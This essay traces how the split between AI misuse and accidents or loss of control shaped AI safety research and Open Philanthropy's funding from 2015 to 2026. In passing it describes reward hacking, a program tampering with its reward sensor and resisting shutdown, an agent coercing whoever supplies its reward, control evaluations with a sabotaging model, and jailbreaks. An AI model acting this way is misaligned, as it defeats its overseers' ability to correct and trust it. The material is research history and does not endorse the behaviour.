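# How the split between misuse and loss of control shaped AI safety research agendas

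## The two categories and where they came from

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Since about 2015, funders, researchers and policymakers have mostly sorted these harms into two groups: harm that people use AI systems to cause, and harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody wanted. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this division "a prevailing approach", and it has since appeared in company policies and government reports. The division is harmless if it only labels work that people would have done anyway, but it matters if a funder or laboratory neglects a danger because it fits neither group or belongs to the group that someone else is supposed to handle.

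### Five terms and one question

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. For example, a fraudster clones a woman's voice from her holiday videos and phones her father to ask for money; the software works perfectly. Until about 2020, "accident" was the usual word for harm from an AI system behaving in ways its designers did not intend. The stock example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits somebody. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. For example, a chatbot that a shop trains to raise its customer ratings might learn to promise refunds that the shop does not give.

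Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system or a group of them. A small, temporary version would be trading programs that sell to one another faster than anyone at the exchange can halt them. The writers who worry most about it have a permanent version in mind. Structural risk, finally, is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, and that changing one person or system would not have prevented. For example, job applicants use AI to send out hundreds of applications each, employers use AI to filter them, and hiring gets worse for everyone even though every program works as intended.

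The two-way split depends on who, if anyone, intended the harm. Rob Bensinger described this test in a comment on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post in which the AI researcher David Krueger attacked the division. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or something about as final.) Bensinger asked whether an AI's developers intended the terrible thing it did. If someone tries to become dictator with a powerful AI but can't make it obey, he counted that as an accident, because what they wanted makes no difference once they can't get it.

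The test is ambiguous because people disagree about whose intention counts. Bensinger asked about the developers' intention. The company that sold the voice-cloning tool didn't intend for anyone's father to be defrauded, so on a strict reading of his test the fraud would be an accident, which can't be right. The usual definitions of misuse are based on the user's intention. In most of the early scenarios, one team builds a single powerful machine and switches it on, so the developers are also the users. Once a company sells access to millions of strangers, the developers and users are different people.

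Intention also doesn't distinguish accidents from structural risks, since nobody wants either. To separate them, Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether the danger would have stayed much the same if any one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might have saved the pedestrian, but one job applicant's restraint would have left the flood of applications much the same. People who consider only intention will either classify that flood as an accident or leave it out.

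### Safety and security at a nuclear plant

Engineers had already made this distinction in older industries such as nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Group, an expert panel under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set it out in the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010). Safety work aims to prevent accidents, which can start with earthquakes, burst pipes, power cuts or operators who follow the wrong procedure. Security work aims to prevent intentional acts such as sabotage or the theft of nuclear material, so its planners have to account for people who study the defences and look for a way round them.

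Safety and security have the same purpose at a nuclear power plant, which is to keep radioactive material inside, and they rely on many of the same structures. The containment building holds in a release after an accident and also shields the reactor from attackers. But the two can conflict. Barriers that slow intruders also slow staff who are trying to get out, or to get in and deal with an emergency. Guards may take up firing positions that put equipment needed for safety in their field of fire. The panel therefore wanted operators and regulators to handle safety and security together. By 2010 the IAEA had published a wide range of requirements and guidance on safety, but comparatively little on security.

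The border between safety and security is also inexact, as the IAEA concedes in its 2022 glossary. The agency says security concerns intentional acts and safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause", so a leak caused by a saboteur falls under both.

### From Bostrom's list to *Superintelligence*

The first people to write at length about AI catastrophe came to it by speculating about the far future, and they did not initially divide the risks into misuse and loss of control. In their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) credit one of its central ideas to the mathematician I. J. Good. In the 1960s Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones. He said it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people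 how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) already contained most of the later categories. It sorted catastrophes by outcome. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, whether accidental or deliberate. In "crunches", humanity survives but never fulfils its potential. "Shrieks" are futures that turn out narrow, and "whimpers" are futures that slowly lose what people value. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how probable he thought they were. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, describing a malicious person who releases microscopic self-copying robots that destroy the living world. A badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, came fourth. In his example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

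The malicious actors on Bostrom's list mostly use other technologies, such as nanotechnology and engineered viruses. AI appears mainly as a machine with the wrong goal. Bostrom also imagined a small group controlling the first superintelligence and imposing its own values on the world, but he classified that under repressive regimes. Another entry covered "accidental misuse" of nanotechnology, a phrase that would be a contradiction under the later split. There he warned that the line between accidental and deliberate harm can blur. He compared this to nuclear war, which may start by accident, but only because states chose to build large arsenals and keep them on hair-trigger alert.

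By 2008 the emphasis had narrowed to unintended failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He divided failures to build a benevolent AI into technical and philosophical ones. In a technical failure, the system does not do what its builders think it will. Yudkowsky's example, which he admitted might be apocryphal, was a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. It passed the researchers' tests but did no better than chance at the Pentagon. The pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In a philosophical failure, the builders may get exactly what they asked for, but they asked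 for the wrong thing. For example, sincere idealists might program a machine to install their favourite political system.

Malice plays little part in Yudkowsky's argument. He thought it important that people who cause huge catastrophes need not be evil, because people who look for evil in themselves and find none conclude that they are safe. The machine needs no ill will either. It "neither hates you, nor loves you", but has a use for your atoms. This gives a reason for leaving misuse aside, whether or not he meant it as one. If nobody yet knows how to aim such a system, it matters rather little who is aiming it. Bensinger's ruling on the failed dictator, fifteen years later, rests on the same idea.

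AI also departs from the nuclear pattern here. A burst pipe does not resist repair, but Yudkowsky expected that a superhuman AI with faulty goals might resist correction, and would probably succeed. An AI with an unintended fault would then act much like an intruder looking for gaps, and people working on it would need some of the security planner's habits as well as the safety engineer's.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this line of thought together and introduced it to a much larger public. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13*, its ninth chapter split what Bostrom called the control problem in two. The first part is an old difficulty between people, getting an employee to carry out a sponsor's wishes. The second part, getting the AI to carry out the developer's wishes, is new, and the field's effort went there. Burden and colleagues describe the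 work of those years as mainly about the difficulty of specifying goals for a superintelligence and predicting what it would do. They date the wider interest in catastrophic misuse of AI, and in AI's effects on nuclear stability, to after 2014. Within this small community, then, unintended harm had a literature and a research institute before AI misuse became a regular part of the subject.

### Why "accident" gave way

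The word "accident" later drew criticism. Bensinger, who was willing to defend it, thought its main problem was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. Krueger objected that it makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who should have known better. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Ordinary usage largely supports Shah, though another commenter pointed out that road-safety specialists have been dropping the word for much the same reason Krueger gave.

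By 2025, at least one textbook no longer treated accidents as a main category of risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter for students of AI safety, sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and the effects of AI's spread through society. It lists accidents only as a "risk amplifier", something that makes the main risks worse, alongside corporate indifference and competitive pressure. One textbook is not enough to date the change, but it shows what some newcomers are now taught.

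The newer terms, "misalignment" and "loss of control", do not mean the same thing as "accident". The car that fails to see a pedestrian has had an accident, but it did not have the wrong aim in any interesting sense. The chatbot that offers false refunds is misaligned, but the shop can still switch it off. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, an AI takeover requires a system that is both misaligned and able to overpower humanity. The reference site Effective Altruism Concepts similarly distinguishes a machine that people find difficult to interfere with from one whose behaviour does not reflect human values. People could lose control of a system that continues to behave well, at least for a time, and someone could release an uncontrollable system on purpose.

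The current split pairs a cause, misuse, with a condition it can lead to, loss of control. The older split between misuse and accident was more consistent because both terms named causes.

"Misalignment" is also ambiguous, because a system has to be aligned with somebody. Burden and colleagues allow that this may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An AI that faithfully helps a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster, and the harm is misuse. But Grey and Segerie at one point define misalignment as conflict with human values, whatever the developers intended, and by that definition the same AI might also count as misaligned.

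### Signs of influence, and other explanations

If the classification steered research rather than merely describing it, it should have left traces. The easiest to find are scope statements, which set out the risks a paper covers and excludes. When a paper excludes a risk because it is misuse and the paper is about accidents, the classification has at least nominally shaped its scope. Scope statements are weak evidence by themselves, since people often write them after choosing the subject. Funding records are better evidence. A funder that publishes a list of risks, as the foundation Open Philanthropy did, and then pays for work on only some of them leaves a record that outsiders can check. This record is the strongest evidence when the list came before the grants. The third trace is institutional design, where each category has its own teams, rules and experts. In the nuclear field, for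 example, the IAEA has published much more guidance on safety than on security.

The nuclear case also gives a reason not to read too much into such traces. Operators and regulators gave security far more attention after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they had new evidence that terrorists might attack a plant. That change did not require a new distinction between safety and security.

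Rival explanations include evidence and tractability, meaning how easily people can make progress on a problem. Burden and colleagues write that many of the challenges posed before 2014 seemed intractable, partly because a superintelligence can by definition outsmart everyone. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, then gave a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like, and experimental work grew. Researchers who choose problems they can get results on would have taken up this experimental work under any list of risks.

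Research agendas also depend on who is available to do the work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people concerned with misuse looked for lessons in biotechnology and other dual-use fields, whose discoveries can serve good or harmful ends, while people concerned with accidents looked to machine learning scientists and engineers. A laboratory full of machine learning engineers would probably work on accidents even without a taxonomy. The categories can also affect who takes part, because organisers who have defined their subject as accidents are unlikely to invite a historian.

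The last rival explanation is that actors plan around what they can change. A company can retrain its own model and turn away dangerous customers, but it cannot make its competitors slow down. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that efforts by single companies or countries suited problems such as accidental bias in an algorithm, and that many other risks needed joint action. So a company that leaves structural risk out of its plans may be listing only what it can do. This explanation is the hardest to separate from the influence of the categories, because people often choose the categories with possible actions in mind. Grey and Segerie divided risks by who or what bears primary responsibility in order to find where intervention would help. Their ideas about what to do shaped the list, which may in turn shape what students of their textbook decide to do.

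The most convincing evidence that the split itself directed work would be a case where an actor had good evidence and capable people, and could have reduced a risk, but dropped it because it belonged to the wrong category. Without such a case, the best evidence is a funder or an author who gives the category as the reason for a decision.

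## How Open Philanthropy's list of risks directed its money

Open Philanthropy published a list of AI risks before spending much on any of them, so outsiders can check whether its later spending matched the list. The funder grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), and its older pages now appear under the new name.

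### The 2015 investigation

The first version of the list is in Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Staff wrote it in 2015 as a "shallow investigation", a quick look at a field to decide whether it deserves a longer one. They summarised the danger as "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents", but the body uses slightly different headings, "Loss of control of advanced agents" and "Peace, security, and privacy".

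On loss of control, Open Philanthropy's staff mostly followed Bostrom's argument about a superintelligence with a flawed goal, but they also included a concern from Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised them. He pointed out that people already delegate tasks such as trading to programs whose inner workings they can't see. He suggested that if such programs took over executive functions in government and the economy, people might lose the ability to understand them or intervene. This could happen even if no single machine had a bad goal.

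Under peace, security and privacy, the staff listed cyberattacks, governments' use of AI to sift surveillance data, and AI that runs a country's military strategy. They added that such a system might upset nuclear deterrence if one country merely expected another to gain it. Dario Amodei, their other main adviser and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, though also one of the hardest to do anything about.

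The two headings therefore covered much that is neither misuse nor accident. The deterrence scenario and Steinhardt's opaque programs would both count as structural risks today. The staff left out technological unemployment and the legal and moral standing of AI systems. They wrote that these were concerns they had "not examined closely" and might return to.

Open Philanthropy also noticed that the most active organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, had not made risks to peace, security and privacy a major focus. It thought these risks might matter as much as loss of control. Because Open Philanthropy looks for important problems that others neglect, this was a reason to put misuse first.

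In Coefficient Giving's 2015 investigation, Amodei and Steinhardt proposed five lines of research to reduce unintended harm: programs that learn people's values instead of relying on hand-written goals, programs that can tell when they are likely to be wrong, decisions that people can understand, performance that holds up in unfamiliar settings, and better user interfaces. On weaponisation and misuse, the staff had only a question for later about what anyone could do, "especially in terms of policy research or advocacy".

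Open Philanthropy's staff were more nervous about policy advocacy than about any other kind of work. They thought it was too early to campaign for regulation, and guessed that technical research was less likely to lead to regulation than work in law, policy or ethics. They reasoned that if computer scientists seemed to be addressing the risks, other people would see less need for rules.

### Karnofsky's three groups

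The list took its lasting form in May 2016, in Holden Karnofsky's blog post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its main title with the investigation. Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the year and that Open Philanthropy would devote more senior staff time to it than to any other cause. He judged causes by their importance, neglectedness, and tractability. He considered AI important because of the prospect of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more.

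Karnofsky sorted the dangers into misuse risks, accident risks and "other risks". The misuse risk was that AI might speed up the development of an enormously powerful technology, which authoritarians, terrorists or other people seeking power could then acquire. He thought the possible damage was nearly limitless, but that misuse shouldn't dominate people's thinking about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies.

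Accident risks came from AI systems that pursue the goals people give them in increasingly effective and unexpected ways. Programmers might specify a goal that differs from the one they have in mind, or a system might fail to notice that its circumstances have changed. Harmful behaviour can be hard to tell from clever behaviour, and it might appear only in real situations that tests had not reproduced. Karnofsky treated a possible race between institutions to deploy powerful AI as something that would make them careless about accidents. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions, but he warned that people he had talked to disagreed widely about this.

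"Other risks" would come from the widespread use of AI, rather than from a particular accident or misuse. Karnofsky's example was automation, which might worsen inequality and leave many people with worse jobs. He said Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely" to focus on such risks because they would probably develop gradually, giving people chances to respond, and would do less extreme damage, with less chance of a global catastrophe. He also considered them somewhat less neglected, and added that the decision could easily change.

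These reasons concern speed, severity and neglect, not whether the harm has a culprit. They fit job losses reasonably well, at least on the assumptions of 2016, though later writers have argued that gradual harms can be catastrophic too. They fit the deterrence scenario badly. A nuclear crisis can unfold in hours, its damage would be extreme, and Amodei had described the problem as understudied. The scenario had a place under "peace, security and privacy" in 2015, but Karnofsky's account doesn't include it under misuse, which is about power in the wrong hands, or under accidents or "other risks". He may just have been writing briefly, since he referred readers to earlier pages for detail. But "misuse", which names a cause, had replaced a heading that named a subject, and this left no obvious place for a danger that nobody intends.

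### Why accidents were easier to fund

Karnofsky had long suspected that technical work on accidents was futile, because AI would look completely different by the time it was dangerous. He changed his mind because he came to think that transformative AI might arrive fairly soon, and because he learned from researchers about problems that someone could start working on immediately.

He described one of these problems for non-technical readers. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to behave in whatever way earns the most "reward", a number it receives from its surroundings. The AI company DeepMind had trained such a program to play Atari games, with the score as the reward. A more capable program with access to the wider world might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, so that it always shows the maximum. The program would then have a reason to stop anyone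 from switching it off or repairing the sensor. Tampering is a mathematically correct solution to the problem the designers set, and it might not appear until the program was capable enough to find it. The task for researchers is to design a program that pursues what people care about rather than the number that stands in for it.

Work of this kind might lead directly to safer systems. Even if it didn't, it would bring together people who could work on later, more serious versions of the problems. Karnofsky thought it would be hard to build such a community without concrete technical problems to offer. In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new research agenda that listed such problems.

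Karnofsky wrote that he was also particularly interested in ways to minimise misuse. He hoped that institutions with policy expertise would work through scenarios and decide how governments, companies and researchers should react. But he was wary of funding this work, because people whose job was to think and talk about misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible, which might lead governments to regulate too soon. He believed that early regulation would slow down useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also feared that talk of danger would turn AI researchers who opposed regulation against the whole subject, and he needed them for the work on accidents.

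His compromise was to look for institutions that could give credible public advice on whether and when governments should step in, even if they advised against it for the foreseeable future. He reasoned that premature regulation was already a real possibility, so careful analysis would probably help.

Karnofsky also argued that research on accidents would help with misuse indirectly. If it found promising solutions, people could turn to misuse, and if it found that accidents were a large and difficult problem, the research was extremely valuable. But the same argument applies to misuse research, which would either find easy remedies and free people to work on accidents or uncover a hard problem that deserved the money, so the argument gives no reason to start with one rather than the other.

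### What the early grants paid for

The clearest early example was a grant to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records $5,555,550 over five years to launch a research centre under him. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced the grant on 29 August, three months after Karnofsky's post. That September, the press article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called it the funder's biggest grant in the field so far.

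The centre's proposed topics almost all concerned accident risk. Its researchers might study how machines can learn human values from text and video, how to define goals with vague terms such as "health", and how human inconsistency affects attempts to write values down. Six of Russell's seven named collaborators were computer scientists and the seventh was a psychologist, so none specialised in security or international relations.

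Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a $200,000 supplement to the centre's funding in November 2019. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years in January 2021. Together with the earlier grant, these come to about $17.7 million.

The money probably made a difference. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell did not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and staff knew of no one else likely to provide it soon. It is harder to say whether the list made a difference. Staff didn't mention misuse or accidents in their recorded reasons for the grant. They wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field, make it easier for researchers to join, and back a senior academic with a good reputation. They did note that Russell was unusually focused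 on "the specific risks we are most focused on". But he was a candidate before Karnofsky had written his list. Staff had discussed a possible grant with him several times before AI became a priority, and GiveWell's notes of a conversation with him date from February 2014.

Some of Open Philanthropy's earliest AI money also went beyond the list. In 2015 it co-funded a grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The programme's call for proposals included labour market forecasts and policies for a society with little employment, subjects that Open Philanthropy's staff had just set aside. The staff relied on an expert panel to choose the grantees, so the call reflects the institute's interests at least as much as theirs.

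The people involved are another part of the explanation. Daniel Dewey, the staff member who handled much of the AI work, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and been an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, neither of which had concentrated on misuse. Amodei and Steinhardt were machine learning researchers. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. With these advisers, Open Philanthropy would probably have found good projects on accidents first even without its list.

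Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an older page about the programme, gives running totals of more than 240 grants and $370 million but doesn't break them down by type of risk. Its wording gives some indication of the programme's priorities. Staff named misuse, accidents and "harmful societal effects" as dangers, then offered to support technical research to reduce accidents and policy work to help society prepare. A later version changed the third danger to "drastic societal change" and again singled out accidents as something grants should reduce. Both versions give misuse as a reason for concern, but the stated aims include it only implicitly, as part of preparing society.

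### The 2025 call for technical research

Nine years after Karnofsky's post, Open Philanthropy offered much more money for technical work. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), staff said they expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, and could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Individual grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million. Staff said they were motivated by the risk of misalignment, the chance that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them". They acknowledged other risks but said this one especially interested them, and warned that applicants might have to connect their proposals to it.

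Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that their selection of areas leaned towards subjects their grant evaluators already knew, and was not a list of the objectively most important problems. This may have led the funder to repeat its early choices. If a funder spends a decade building up one kind of expertise, the people available to judge new proposals will tend to have it.

Jailbreak research can serve work on either misuse or loss of control. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers tried to forbid, such as helping to build a bomb. The person who writes it is usually trying to misuse the model, or to show that somebody could. The call's detailed guide, Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), puts jailbreaks in the same area as "unintentional misalignment", where a model misbehaves although nobody has asked it to. Staff grouped the two because both show how well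 developers can instil rules in a model, and they counted the area among their favourites.

Within this area, Open Philanthropy cared more about inputs that set off bad behaviour by accident than about inputs containing harmful instructions, and described this as being more interested in "safety" than in "security". Applicants could still propose harder and more realistic tests of whether a model will carry out a malicious request. But if two researchers studied the same model with much the same tools, the one whose experiment involved no intent to harm would have an advantage. Intent, which separates misuse from loss of control, was therefore a stated criterion for funding.

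Unlearning is another subject in the guide where funding would reduce both misuse and loss of control. It means removing knowledge from a model so thoroughly that even someone with full access to the model's internal workings can't recover it. A developer might remove virology to keep the model from helping someone build a biological weapon, or facts about how companies monitor their models to keep it from evading its overseers. Coefficient Giving gave both motives but did not star unlearning as a favourite.

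Open Philanthropy's staff had a technical reason to separate misuse from misalignment in control evaluations. In these exercises, one team plays a model that wants to sabotage its developers, while another tries to get useful work out of it safely. The saboteurs usually have to complete a harmful act before being caught, which makes the defenders' job much easier than preventing every jailbreak. An experiment designed for misalignment may therefore be less informative about malicious users, even though the defences overlap. The staff gave no comparable reason for their preference in jailbreak research.

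### What funders supported in 2025 and 2026

The sums have grown quickly since. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the programme reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker that supported many people early in their careers, granted just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

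The largest grants still go mainly to work on misalignment and loss of control. The funder's biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, will support Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, known for its work on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years. The forecasting and data group Epoch AI will get $68 million over three years, partly for new programmes on the economics of AI. Spending on misuse is harder to count because the separate biosecurity budget, which rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, may pay for much of the defence against AI-designed pathogens.

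Other funders have also become important. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compiled the following figures, many of which are estimates. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The Bulletin's 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own total because the two count different sets of grants.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Stated interests in AI |
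|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control; some work on wider disruption |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Advice to large donors; its own call on concentration of power |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between AI systems |
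| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Restrictions on AI development; good examples of its use |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research on AI safety |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has tried dividing its work differently. *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* (2026) explains that the fund added two tracks in 2024, for freedom and fairness, each with its own evaluators. Every eligible application can go before all three panels, so evaluators with other priorities can still consider a project that doesn't look like AI safety to the main panel. The 2026 main round, which includes these tracks, has $14–28 million, according to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

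Several funders now pay for work on structural risk, though they seldom use the term. The most explicit is Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year, for work on how AI might let a small group gain lasting control over everyone else. This could happen through large-scale misuse, such as an AI company secretly training its model to serve one person. But Longview also described how it could begin without a plot. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and judges who could refuse an order, and that protection disappears if AI does those jobs.

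Longview's twelve priority areas include "political economy for a changed world", which returns to the labour-market questions of 2015. AI might depress wages and cause mass unemployment. Governments might come to rely on revenue from AI and lose their financial reason to care about citizens, much as some oil states have. Longview wanted models of these threats and designs for taxes and institutions that could withstand them, because it thought a society that handled them badly would be more likely to end in despotism. But staff asked for a tight focus on power "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities", and in the area on autonomous weapons they gave lower priority to crisis escalation.

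Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing side, which is separate from its work on catastrophic risks, has also taken up these subjects. In June 2026 it offered $10–30 million for research and policy on how transformative AI will affect people, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is 1–3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in the same year.

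Foundations outside the AI safety field also fund work on AI's societal effects. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the AI Now Institute to study accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. This partly supports Karnofsky's belief that such risks would be less neglected. But he made that judgement when hardly anyone funded work on accidents, and it needs revisiting now that a single funder plans to commit over $1 billion a year to AI safety.

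### Stakes, neglect and the categories

By its own account, Open Philanthropy chose what to fund by how much was at stake, with little regard for the category of risk. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, its chief executive, Berger, and a senior colleague, Oehlsen, wrote that a focus on the highest-stakes risks was one thing that hadn't changed since the early days. The funder's rules for grants on AI policy and law support this account. In its *Request for proposals* on AI governance, which was open in 2024, staff excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophe but did not exclude any type of cause. Besides misalignment and weapons of mass destruction, they listed a third extreme risk, that rapid technological change might disrupt institutions and the balance of power.

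The funder returned to the deterrence problem through this third risk. Berger and Oehlsen listed it beside misuse and loss of control, and wrote of military systems changing so fast that countries might escalate a crisis by mistake. If the funder had selected risks only by those two categories, it should have left out a danger that involved neither a malicious actor nor a faulty machine. It seems to have included this one because of its severity, although Berger and Oehlsen named only misuse and loss of control when they gave examples of the highest-stakes risks a little further on.

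Neglect explains much less. Open Philanthropy's staff believed in 2015 that existing groups had paid less attention to misuse than to loss of control, and that misuse might be just as important. If funding had followed neglect, misuse would have come first. A shortage of concrete technical projects and the fear of early regulation held it back in 2016, but both reasons have since weakened. Researchers now have plenty of technical work on misuse, including jailbreak defences, and Berger and Oehlsen thought governments should be using many of the policy tools they already have. They also listed protections against malicious users among the research they value and partly fund, so misuse has not been excluded. The preference for "safety" over "security" in 2025 persisted after Karnofsky's reasons had weakened, so the categories themselves probably had some influence on it, if only a small one.

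The categories may have mattered more for "other risks". Karnofsky applied sensible tests of speed, severity and neglect, but he applied them to the group as a whole, and his only example was job losses. If he had tested each danger separately, the collapse of nuclear deterrence would have passed all three tests.

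## Two research agendas that each took one half

Researchers divided the subject much as Open Philanthropy had. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published by six machine learning researchers in June 2016, lists technical problems related to accidents. Karnofsky linked to it from his post on AI risk. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a long report published in February 2018 by 26 people from universities, think tanks, companies and campaign groups, covers deliberate attacks. Each document states what it leaves out. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both.

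### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may come from the poor design of real AI systems. They noted that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing this risk. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but left it to others. They weren't entirely consistent about the label, and near the end they listed most of these subjects under "Related Problems in Safety". A footnote there separated "security", where a criminal fools somebody's face recognition system, from "abuse", where a criminal trains a hacking program to break into a website.

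Amodei explained the paper's origins in an interview for Conn's *Transcript* (2016), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute. He had worked on speech recognition, where a system trained on American speakers could be almost as good as a human listener and then fail badly on other accents. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study the kinds of systems people were already building. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the new problems as minor at the time but important for future systems.

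A year later, Amodei described the method in Wiblin's interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). Researchers could not experiment on a machine with general human-level intelligence because none existed, but they could look for a "short term bridge", a similar fault in an existing system, and test remedies on that. A game-playing program with the wrong goal has the same fault as a superintelligence with the wrong goal, though the superintelligence would do far more damage.

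"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where in the design process something goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, choose a good objective that is impractical to check often, or choose a good objective but train the system badly. The paper illustrated its five research problems with an imaginary office cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning.

**Negative side effects.** A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path because going around it would take longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot should leave alone. A general penalty for changes to the room would also make the robot resist changes made by people. A better penalty would be based on how the room differs from how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define when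 the robot is already holding something heavy.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent's choices determine what happens next, but showed that the measure was inadequate. A robot that can cut the power to a million houses by pressing one button has only one bit of empowerment, because it has only two options. If someone in the room is writing down the robot's every move, it has maximum empowerment, even if it affects nothing else. They suggested starting with a simple simulation in which an agent moves a block through a room full of vases. Experimenters would change the layout each time and test whether the agent learned to avoid the vases without being told to.

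A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, which is an example of reward hacking. If its designners notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Amodei later found another case in a boat-racing game, which he described to Wiblin. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program circled in a small lagoon full of targets and never finished the race.

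One proposed defence was a second system that looks for behaviour the first one rates highly but a human would reject. Designers could also plant weaknesses as tripwires and stop any agent that exploited them. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent may have an incentive to get its reward by coercing or harming the person who supplies it, a concern familiar from the superintelligence argument.

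**Scalable oversight.** A cleaning robot in an office should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. Asking people about every object would be impractical, so it has to learn from a few answers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested testing this kind of learning by having a program balance a pole on a moving cart while seeing its reward in only 10% of attempts, chosen at random. The test would measure whether the program learned nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward every time. Atari games would come next.

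**Safe exploration.** A learning robot has to try things, but it shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers who trained robot helicopters could write a rule that took control near the ground. Such rules work when only a few things might go wrong and designers can foresee them, which is less likely with a program that runs a power grid. An alternative is to let the helicopter experiment only when it is high enough to recover.

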